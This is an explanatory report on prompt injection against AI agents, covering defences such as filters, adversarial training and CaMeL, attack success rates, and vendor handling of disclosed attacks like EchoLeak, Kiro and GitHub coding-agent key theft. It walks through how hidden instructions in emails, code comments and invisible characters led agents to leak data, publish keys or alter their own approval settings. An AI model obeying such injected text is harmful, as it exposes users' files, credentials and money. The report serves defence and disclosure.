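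Two filters reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. One used DeBERTa, a small language model that developers can train as a classifier, and the other, PromptArmor, asks a larger language model to find and remove injections. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor but only 40% with DeBERTa. A third defence, MELON, reruns a task with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, that suggests something other than the request is directing it. MELON didn't help, and attacks succeeded in 20% of cases.

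All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test probably used 40 cases. If so, successful attacks fell from seven to three with the filters, which could easily be chance. The gap in completed tasks, 36 against 16, is too large to be chance.

A determined attacker could get past either filter more often than these cases did, because the cases didn't target a particular filter. An attacker with access to the same product can try different wordings until one gets through, then send only that version.

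### Training the model to resist

Vendors can train the model to ignore the attacker's text even after reading it. Finding enough good attacks to train on is difficult because human testers are slow, and the model may learn to resist only the attacks they thought of.

OpenAI therefore trained a language model to attack its own browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, often several times. The resignation letter example came from this process. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked.

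OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger version, which trains an attacking model and several defending models together. The attacker, GPT-Red, earns a reward for each valid, successful attack. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. If they were rewarded only for resisting, they could do well by refusing to do anything.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which greatly reduced some known weaknesses. An early version of GPT-Red had found what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which apparently use the same trick Ye and colleagues studied, imitating a model's reasoning. These attacks could work 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, but worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more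 legitimate requests.

GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But the model was trained against GPT-Red, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. GPT-Red had broken nearly every earlier model it faced.

The 0.05% is also weak evidence about attacks through emails and web pages, because it covers only direct injections. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (a document in which a model provider describes its tests of a model) defines a direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on Sol, about 75 times the direct rate.

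### How often attacks succeeded in 2026

Other published rates vary widely with the model and the setting. Anthropic tested its models against repeated attacks. VentureBeat reported the February results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported the June results for Claude Fable 5. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, picked out a harder test from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported OpenAI's October result for a newer model. The last row of the table comes from Nakibly and Babo's test of attacks they found on GitHub.

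| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a computer screen | First attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | At least one success in 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacker adapts | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over attempts | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
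| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Search and function calling | Benchmark score | 9.0%, 5.4% and 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Benchmark score | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Real attacks from GitHub, fake tools | One per attack | 19% (8 of 43) |

The rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 are presumably shares of all attempts, so they can't be compared with the 78.6%, which is the share of cases in which at least one of 200 attempts worked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be compared either, because the companies used different attacks and tasks.

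Even one model's results depend heavily on the setting. Luna, the smallest version of GPT-5.6, had the lowest rate of the three in OpenAI's indirect tests but the highest in the search and function-calling test. It was also the only one of Nakibly and Babo's five models to carry out any of the GitHub attacks. Although the GitHub result rests on only 43 attempts, it would tell someone choosing a model to sort bug reports more than OpenAI's average would.

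Models seem to be getting harder to attack. Claude Fable 5's attack success rate was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's on the same coding test. In September, Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injections.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Fixed tests can make a model look safer than it is, because the attacks don't change when a defence improves. According to NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra resisted every known attack in a test of connectors, which link a model to outside services. On the harder search and function-calling test, Sol failed about 9% of the time. *The Devil is in the Context* reports a similar gap between its new cases and the older attacks, all of which the same model had resisted.

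Attackers who adapt succeed much more often. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on a copy of a test from a public competition in indirect prompt injection, apparently the one described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The 13% therefore reflected the human testers' skill and effort as much as the model's resistance.

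Few criminals have anything like GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps for internal use. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. But an attacker may not need to match GPT-Red, because robbing one company takes only one working attack, and more capable public models should make such attacks cheaper to find.

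Attackers can also practise on a simulated copy of an agent, where its operator won't see the failed attempts. In another test, GPT-Red did this before attacking an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. All its failed attempts took place in the simulation. It then used what it had learned to get the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

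### What happens over many attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high overall risk if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 300 attempts, it rises to about 95%.

If indirect attacks succeed 3.77% of the time, the average for GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker needs only 19 independent attempts for a better-than-even chance of at least one success. If they succeed 0.05% of the time, the attacker needs almost 1,400 attempts, but someone with a list of email addresses can send that many emails in minutes.

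Real attempts aren't independent, however. If one of 100 malicious emails always fools a certain assistant and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding every time and a 99% chance of never succeeding. An attacker who sends each of the 100 emails once will succeed exactly once.

In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth attempt. In about a fifth of cases all 200 attempts failed, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attack on a hard one raises the chance of success very little.

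Attempts also stop being independent if either side learns from them. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, and a vendor who notices the failures can make later attempts less likely to succeed. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and may reveal themselves in the process.

For a vendor with millions of users, the bigger danger may be that the same attack works everywhere. Many users share the same model and software, so an email that works against one assistant will probably work against many others until the vendor changes something. The 63% calculation doesn't account for this. Two products could have the same average success rate even if one has a small, steady number of thefts and the other has none for a year, then thousands in a day.

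### Asking the user first

With an approval step, the software pauses before an important action and shows the user what the agent is about to do. OpenAI's browser agent is supposed to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. If a prompt injection made the agent write a resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for, the user would probably notice before approving it.

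User approval works best when ordinary code decides which actions need it. If the agent's model decides, an injection that changes what the model does might also make it classify an action as too minor to need approval. If code requires the user to approve every outgoing email, the attacker has to fool the user as well.

That is often possible, because the user may not notice that a supplier's address differs from the real one by one letter. OpenAI advises users to check each action and the information it would share, but someone with 50 actions to check might save time by doing the work without an agent.

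An approval step also doesn't cover what the agent reads or what it tells the user. An injection that puts a false figure in a summary may need no approval, and the user could then act on that figure. Approval steps reduce usefulness most for agents that work alone for hours, because they have to stop until someone is available to approve the next step.

### Cutting permissions

Removing a permission from an agent protects against every attack that needs that permission, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. OpenAI recommends using Atlas's agent in logged-out mode when a task doesn't require the user's accounts. An injected instruction to forward tax documents would then fail because the agent couldn't open the user's mailbox.

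David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a stranger has no right to search the user's inbox, so a model that has read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the inbox either.

The rule is strict if developers apply it fully. An assistant that summarises email reads messages from many people, so its privileges would have to drop to those of the least trusted sender. It could write the summary but couldn't then look up an order that a customer had asked about. Splitting the work between two models helps only if the summary the first model gives the second doesn't contain an untrusted sender's instructions.

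Limits inside a tool can be less disruptive. The vending machine had a minimum price of $0.50, so GPT-Red couldn't get any item's price below that. The operator could have set each item's minimum just above what it paid for the item. GPT-Red could still have fooled the agent into cutting prices, but the machine wouldn't have lost money on the sales.

### CaMeL and separation by design

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is meant to keep agents more useful by controlling where each piece of information can go. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" idea, which gives tools to one model and untrusted text to another.

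A user might ask an assistant to send the October sales figures to the address in the latest email about the audit. The first model, called the privileged model, receives this request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the latest email about the audit, extracts an address from it, fetches the October figures and sends them to that address.

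An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. To extract the address, it gives the email to the second model, called the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the privileged model.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to search for password-reset messages and forward them, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't start a search. The program has no step that looks for such messages, because the privileged model had already written it without seeing the hidden text.

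A simpler attack is to get the quarantined model to return the attacker's own address. The program would then carry out the intended steps with the wrong recipient. CaMeL also tracks where data came from because, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes, splitting the models may not stop this kind of manipulation.

Every value carries a tag, called a capability, that can record its source and who may receive it. The address's tag would show that it came from an outsider's email, and the sales figures' tag would show that only certain staff may read them. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tags. A policy for the email tool might allow the figures to go only to people who already have access to them. That policy would stop the message, or the system could ask the user to decide.

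### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program and that a value can't enter a tool call unless the policy allows it. Ordinary code enforces both guarantees, so they hold no matter how badly an attacker fools the quarantined model. No filter or trained model can offer this, because each depends on a model correctly judging text an attacker wrote.

The guarantee depends on people writing good policies. If a policy lets confidential files go to any address in the user's contacts, an attacker who gets an address added to the contacts can receive the files. The user's request also has to be trustworthy, and the interpreter has to track the tags without mistakes.

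CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the data is true. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the attacker can still influence the summary. A program may also include a condition, such as paying an invoice if the email says the goods have arrived. The attacker can't add a new payment but might trigger the planned one by lying about the goods, just as a dishonest supplier could deceive a human clerk.

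### CaMeL's test results

Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with tools while exposed to injected text meant to divert them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks there and kept task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it was much more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or limiting which tools the agent can use, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness.

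CaMeL did worse on the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*. It had the lowest attack success rate of any defence tested, at 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. If there were 40 cases, that is one successful attack and 11 completed tasks, compared with three and 36 for PromptArmor. Many companies would choose PromptArmor based on those results. But an adaptive attacker could probably raise PromptArmor's 7.5% attack success rate, while CaMeL's guarantee wouldn't weaken in the same way.

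Much of the lost usefulness probably comes from tasks that CaMeL can't plan in advance. A developer might ask a coding agent to install a program by following the instructions in its documentation. The privileged model can't write those steps without reading the documentation, but then it would no longer be separated from untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that designs with two separate models can't solve such tasks.

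Other defences share this limit. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* found that 34 of the 41 defences it covered couldn't handle tasks in which the user wants the agent to take instructions from something it reads. Such tasks are common in software work, where an agent often has to follow instructions in a configuration file. A defence can score well on a benchmark with few such tasks and still be of little use to a programmer.

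*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a variant meant to make the plan more flexible, which writes the program one line at a time and stores each result. This lets the privileged model build the plan gradually while the two models stay separate, but that model still can't follow steps that exist only in text it isn't allowed to read.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should help where the privileged model could have written a working program but made a mistake. They won't help with the documentation example, because even a perfect planner can't base its plan on a file it hasn't read.

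*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also examines injections that cross from one agent to another. An attacker might put an instruction in a company database, where one agent reads it and passes it to a second in a message. If the second agent treats the message as a trusted request, its privileged model will base its plan on the attacker's words. To prevent this, the agents would need to send the tags along with the data, and every agent in the chain would have to respect them.

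### Can anyone remove the flaw?

In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that prompt injection might never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The agreement is notable because OpenAI, unlike the centre, sells agents and might have preferred to promise a fix.

David C's reason was that the model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI instead compared prompt injection to scams, which continue because scammers keep adapting.

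Results have since improved faster than either statement might suggest. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often on the company's hardest direct injection benchmark as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. If this rate of improvement continued, attacks on the model might become too rare and expensive to interest most criminals.

But a falling rate doesn't guarantee security. A parameterised query blocks even SQL injections that nobody has invented yet, whereas a model that resists 99.95% of one attacker's attempts may fail against another's. OpenAI didn't claim such a guarantee in July, and said it would keep using human testers, layered safeguards and monitoring alongside GPT-Red. Nobody seems to have built a model that enforces the boundary, though David C's argument doesn't prove that no future model could.

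The claim is too strong if it means no product can be secure. CaMeL's quarantined model can still be fooled, but the design prevents that model from choosing the agent's actions. For tasks whose steps can be planned in advance, such as filing invoices or sending a named report to a named person, this comes close to the protection that parameterised queries gave databases against SQL injection.

It is much more convincing for general-purpose agents, because their users want them to follow some of the instructions they read. A coding agent should obey a line in the documentation that tells it to install a library, but not a line that tells it to upload the user's passwords. Both lines are instructions in the same untrusted file, so even a perfect boundary between instructions and data wouldn't settle which to follow. The agent has to judge what its user would want. Human employees need the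 same judgement, and scammers sometimes fool them, so OpenAI's comparison is a good one here.

OWASP advises developers to assume the model will be fooled and to design the rest of the system accordingly. To work out what that means for a particular product, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. If an email assistant can search the inbox and send messages, the attacker could steal the user's mail. If the assistant can only save drafts for the user to send, the attacker could fill the drafts folder and hope the user sends one without reading it.

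## What happened after individual attacks were reported?

Vendors' responses to reports of prompt injection have ranged from a fix within a week to a refusal to change anything. In nearly all the well-documented cases, a researcher demonstrated the attack and nobody is known to have lost data. The main exception is a February 2026 attack on Cline, a coding agent, in which someone stole a key and used it to publish a malicious version of the agent.

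### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security privately told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the flaw let an outsider steal information from the emails and files that Copilot could read for an employee. The outsider only had to send one email, and the employee didn't have to open it. The theft would happen when the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email along with the company's documents.

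Microsoft already had several defences, but Aim's attack got past all of them. Aim evaded a filter for injected instructions by wording the email as a request to its human recipient. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed one way of writing them, which also worked for images. The employee's app loaded images automatically, so an image address could carry the stolen data out. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Teams service that would fetch content from any site, including the attacker's.

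Microsoft reportedly made its first changes in April and finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On June 11, Microsoft published a CVE and Aim published its findings. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10. The CVE entry, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, describes the flaw as "AI command injection", so a CVE search for "prompt injection" could miss it.

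Microsoft found no evidence that anyone except the researchers had used EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known instance of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a product in real use. The attack wasn't very new either. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

Microsoft could look for earlier thefts because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. Employees would have been unlikely to notice one, because the email instructed Copilot not to mention it and the leak looked like a broken image.

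The fix mostly closed the routes that Aim had used. Microsoft also reportedly gave companies options to exclude outside email from Copilot's sources in some situations. Excluding it would protect against a much wider range of attacks, but Copilot would then answer without messages from customers and suppliers.

A year later, in May 2026, Willison described another leak through image loading in a different Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork. This agent could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain external images, so a user who opened such an email could unknowingly send an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

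### Repeated reports about Amazon's Kiro

Kiro is a coding tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Its agent runs on the developer's computer, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to read files and run programs there. Kiro normally asks the developer before it runs a command.

Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes a way around that approval step. Its author reported the problem on July 15, 2025, the day Kiro came out. Kiro could edit files without asking, including the one that listed which commands needed no approval. An instruction in a code comment could get Kiro to add every command to that list and then run one. An attacker could also have Kiro add a malicious program to another settings file, which listed outside tools for Kiro to start.

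AWS fixed both routes within three weeks. It issued no CVE and had no public bounty programme to pay for the report. The blog had recommended that Kiro ask before writing files and AWS move sensitive settings from the project folder to the user's profile.

Moving the settings alone wouldn't have been enough. In February 2026 two researchers reported that Kiro could still edit a list of outside tools, this time in the user's home folder. One of them explains in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) that hidden text on a web page could get Kiro to add a malicious program to the list and start it. Kiro sometimes displayed a warning, but it loaded the new settings whatever the developer answered. The attack worked within one or two attempts.

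In the demonstration, the developer asked Kiro to fetch a page and follow the instructions on it, which probably made the attack easier. Fishbein argues that a request to summarise a page would also be enough. But a developer who wants Kiro to follow a setup guide hasn't agreed to let it follow instructions in white text one pixel high.

The researchers filed their report through HackerOne on February 11, and on March 6 it reached the AWS team that handles disclosures. On April 3, AWS told them that the latest release contained a fix but did not give the version number. They checked version 0.11.130 and found it safe. In July, Fishbein wrote that Amazon had decided not to issue a CVE.

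However, Amazon had already published a CVE in June for what looks like the same flaw. AWS (2026) credits a different company, Cymulate, and says that versions before 0.11 let injected instructions change files that could run programs. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) lists Fishbein's settings file among those affected. The newest version that Fishbein found vulnerable, 0.10.16, is also earlier than 0.11. Amazon may therefore have refused only to issue a second CVE for the same flaw.

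The Hacker News article was mainly about another Kiro flaw, which became public on August 27, 2026. A malicious project could get the agent to read private information and write it into Kiro's settings. Another Kiro feature then acted on those settings and sent the information to the attacker. For the attack to work, the developer had to open the project through a particular menu and send the agent a message, which could say anything.

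Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, found the flaw and reported it to Amazon on December 11, 2025, according to its *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*. Amazon says it fixed the flaw in its January 15 update, more than seven months before the news coverage. Amazon issued no CVE.

In all these cases, Kiro's agent could change settings that affected how the rest of the software behaved. Requiring approval for every such change would be a more general fix. AWS reported in an October 2025 advisory that it had added approval for some risky commands in Kiro's Supervised mode (AWS, 2025), but trusted projects use Autopilot mode by default, according to Fishbein. The advisory also lists version 0.1.42 as affected, although Embrace The Red had listed it as fixed. Either the first fix was incomplete or the advisory covers a separate flaw.

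### Coding agents on GitHub

In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), security researcher Aonan Guan describes using similar attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Each agent read text from strangers while running on a machine that held the project's access keys. Guan got each one to publish keys on GitHub, where an attacker could collect them.

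Not every project that used these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code, although some projects override this. The Copilot attack also required someone at the project to assign the attacker's issue to the agent. That person would have seen only a harmless request, because the attacker's instructions were hidden in an HTML comment.

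The three vendors responded differently. Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. After confirming that it could, Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 in November, according to The Next Web. It blocked the command Guan had used to list running programs and their keys, added security advice to its documentation, and told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

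Guan told SecurityWeek that Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's system prompt, but left the agent's tools unchanged (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Guan also thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different text, but had not tried a full bypass.

GitHub had the strongest defences of the three. It removed keys from the environment in which Copilot ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for keys and restricted its network access. Guan got past all three defences and reported this, but GitHub closed the report as "informative", calling it a known issue that its staff couldn't reproduce. Guan then sent evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026.

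In its final reply, GitHub still called the problem an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict it further. Guan describes the report as "resolved". If that was also its formal status on HackerOne, a count of resolved reports would include a flaw GitHub was still working on.

By the time Guan published in April 2026, none of the three vendors had issued a CVE or a public advisory. Projects often "pin" a tool, meaning they keep using one version until someone changes it. Guan told The Register that some users had certainly pinned a vulnerable version (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). These users had no public notice telling them to update.

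Guan called blocking individual commands "whack-a-mole", because the same keys were available in system files. Two weeks later, Microsoft reported almost exactly this problem in Claude Code Action, another of Anthropic's tools for GitHub. Anthropic had kept the project's keys away from commands that the agent ran, but not from the tool the agent used to read files. Microsoft's researchers got the agent to open a system file containing a key and print the key in a slightly altered form, so that GitHub's scanner didn't recognise it.

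Microsoft reported this on April 29, and Anthropic blocked access to several sensitive system files on May 5. Microsoft owns GitHub and competes with Anthropic in coding agents, so it had some incentive to publicise the flaw. Anthropic's fix came within a week, which suggests that the finding was sound.

In August 2026, researchers presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that began with a single malicious GitHub issue. All three vendors released mitigations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026). This time Anthropic also assigned a CVE.

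### Attacks outside the laboratory

The attack on Cline used the same general method. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, someone compromised a Claude Code Action workflow at Cline in February 2026 and stole a token for publishing on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The attacker then released version 2.3.0 of Cline, which contained an unauthorised agent. The release was available for about eight hours.

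The theft harmed Cline and put anyone who installed that version at risk. Withdrawing a release prevents new installations but doesn't remove the software from computers that already have it. The details are less certain than those of EchoLeak because trackr.live relied on a news report that cited RyotaK, a security researcher.

RyotaK also found that Claude Code Action trusted accounts labelled as bots without properly checking their permissions. Anthropic fixed this flaw by updating the Action, but fixed the one Microsoft found by updating Claude Code, the program the Action runs. A project that installed only one of the updates would still have had the other flaw.

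Microsoft began its own research after seeing injection attempts in public projects. In one attempt, an issue that looked like a feature request got an AI bot to add hidden code to a documentation page and propose the change. If someone had accepted the change, the code could have stolen visitors' login sessions. The attempt had no known victims. It took place in a copy of a well-known project, where Microsoft thinks the attacker was testing what worked.

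Other accounts of real attacks are harder to check. The Next Web describes an attack that made a purchasing agent treat its approval limit as $500,000 instead of $10,000. The agent then approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. The article doesn't include the company's name or a date.

### Disputes over who should act

Some vendors accept that an attack works but expect users to deal with it. On September 18, 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that Gemini would read characters that people can't see. According to vict0ni in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, an attacker could send a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" to the user but contains extra text for Gemini. The same trick could add an advertisement for a fraudulent shop to Gemini's summary of product reviews.

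Google decided to take no action. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google argued that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that the attacker still has to trick a person. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* described this as leaving responsibility with the user.

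Google has a point, because a misleading summary does no harm until someone acts on it. But careful reading doesn't help, because a user who checks the original invitation won't see the hidden text. A fix also seems easy. Cyber Security News reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the hidden characters, while Grok and DeepSeek had the same weakness as Gemini. Removing the characters wouldn't stop prompt injection, since an attacker could use ordinary words, but it would make an injection easier to spot. FireTail benefits from the attention because it sells a way to detect the characters, but anyone can repeat the test.

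Anthropic initially made users partly responsible for Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a malicious document could get Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. (PromptArmor is a security company that shares its name with the filter discussed earlier.) The upload needed no further approval from the user, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

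Anthropic knew about the underlying flaw before it released Cowork. Researchers had found it in October 2025, and PromptArmor said that Anthropic had "acknowledged but not remediated" it, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). Anthropic advised users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive local files. This advice is sensible for an early test version, but it rules out much of the work people would want an office agent to do, such as sorting invoices or contracts.

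After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated environment where the agent works, to restrict file access. The publicity may have sped up this work, or Anthropic may have already planned it.

Several AI browser vendors received the same report at once, about an attack called BioShocking that was built by the security firm LayerX. The attack makes a browser's agent believe it is playing a game with its own rules, so that handing over private data seems to be part of the game. It fooled ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, among other browsers (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six tools tested leaked data, and most of their vendors had not fixed the problem by June 30, 2026 (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

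Responsibility is less clear when the user has installed the attacker's software. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) describes attacks on agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and other browsers by malicious extensions, small programs that users add to a browser. A vendor could reasonably object that the user chose to install the extension. But an extension that is allowed to change one shopping site could do far more damage if it can also direct an agent with access to the user's email.

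### Comparing the outcomes

| Case | Reported | Change | CVE or bounty | Scope of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Server fix, May 2025 | CVE | The routes used, plus options to exclude outside email |
| Kiro, project settings | July 15, 2025 | Fix by August 5, 2025 | Neither | Particular settings |
| Gemini, hidden characters | September 18, 2025 | None | Neither | None |
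| Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | Command block and new security advice | $100, no CVE | One command |
| Claude Cowork | October 2025, before Cowork's release | Updates under way, January 2026 | None reported | Access to files |
| Kiro, data leak | December 11, 2025 | Fix on January 15, 2026 | No CVE | This leak |
| Kiro, home-folder settings | February 11, 2026 | Fix by April 3, 2026 | CVE credited to another report | Files that can run programs |
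| Gemini CLI Action | Before April 2026 | New warnings in the system prompt | $1,337, no CVE | No change to tools |
| GitHub Copilot agent | By March 2026 | None announced by April 2026 | $500, no CVE | None |
| Claude Code Action, file reading | April 29, 2026 | Fix on May 5, 2026 | None reported | Several system files |
| AI browsers, BioShocking | By June 2026 | Most unfixed on June 30, 2026 | None reported | Varies by vendor |
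| Cline (real attack) | February 2026 | Release withdrawn after about eight hours | Not applicable | The malicious release |

Five of the reports have usable dates for both the report and the fix. The fixes took 6 days for Claude Code Action, at most 21, 35 and 51 days for three Kiro reports, and about four months for EchoLeak. In the slowest Kiro case, the report spent 23 of the 51 days with HackerOne before it reached the AWS team.

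The size of the change probably explains some of the difference. Anthropic only had to block certain files, while Microsoft had to deal with an attack that got past several defences and used a Teams service. The average for these five fixes makes vendors look faster than they are, because it leaves out reports that are still open.

A fix on the vendor's servers also protects users sooner than one they have to install. Microsoft took the longest of the five, but its customers were protected as soon as it finished the fix. A Kiro user who hadn't updated since December 2025 would still have been exposed when Mindgard's attack became public in August.

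If Mindgard had published its report in January, attackers could have used it against everyone who hadn't updated yet. The seven-month delay gave users plenty of time to install the new version, but without a CVE they had less reason to hurry. Researchers also influence publication dates, so Amazon may not be responsible for the whole delay.

Several vendors fixed the reported attack but left a similar one possible elsewhere. Kiro had the same weakness in a second folder, Anthropic had it in a second GitHub tool, and Microsoft had another image leak in a second Copilot product. These were not reworded versions of the original attacks, so retesting the original reports would have shown that the fixes still worked. The vendors would have needed to search the rest of their products for the same mistake.

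Lists of approved addresses also repeatedly failed in a similar way. EchoLeak sent data through Microsoft Teams, and the Copilot agent published keys on GitHub, which its firewall had to allow. Cowork's files went to Anthropic's own upload service. Vendors trust their own services, but attackers can have accounts there too. Checking whose account will receive the data would stop more of these thefts than checking only the web address.

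### Why famous cases are unusual

These cases can't show how often vendors fix prompt injections, because a report's outcome affects whether it becomes public. Researchers who report privately usually wait for a fix before they publish, as Aim did, but they may also publish because a vendor refuses to act, as FireTail did. A report that a vendor accepts and then leaves open for a year may stay private the whole time, so the public record probably overrepresents quick fixes and outright refusals.

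Famous cases also involve unusually persistent researchers. GitHub reopened Guan's report only after Guan had studied the product's code and shown what its filter was for. Someone with less time or skill might have accepted GitHub's first answer, and the report would have stayed closed as "informative", with no payment or news story.

Most of the researchers worked for security companies, which gain customers by demonstrating striking attacks on well-known products. These companies have less reason to write about a small business's customer-service bot, even if it leaks customers' data. Outsiders may never test an assistant that a company built for its own staff.

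Attention can also change a case's outcome. Microsoft knew that Aim would eventually publish a way to steal files from one of its main products, which put the company under more pressure than a flaw in an obscure tool would have. EchoLeak also has a CVE, which is unusual. Slides from Black Hat (2026), a security conference, count the command-injection flaws that researchers reported in coding agents. Two of the four flaws in Claude Code had a CVE, but none of the four in Kiro, three in Cursor or two in Gemini CLI did.

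## What share of reported prompt injections gets mitigated?

Nobody seems to publish a resolution rate for prompt injection alone. HackerOne announced that valid prompt injection reports had grown 540%, but not how many its customers had fixed. The closest figure comes from Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses the security tests that Cobalt runs on its customers' software. Those customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk flaws Cobalt found in their AI products. That figure covers several kinds of flaw, so the rate for prompt injection could be much higher or lower.

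In *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, Bozdemir (2025) wrote for HackerOne that unresolved AI reports were piling up, citing the growth in new reports and a survey of 99 customer representatives. Neither the growth nor the survey shows how many AI reports companies fixed.

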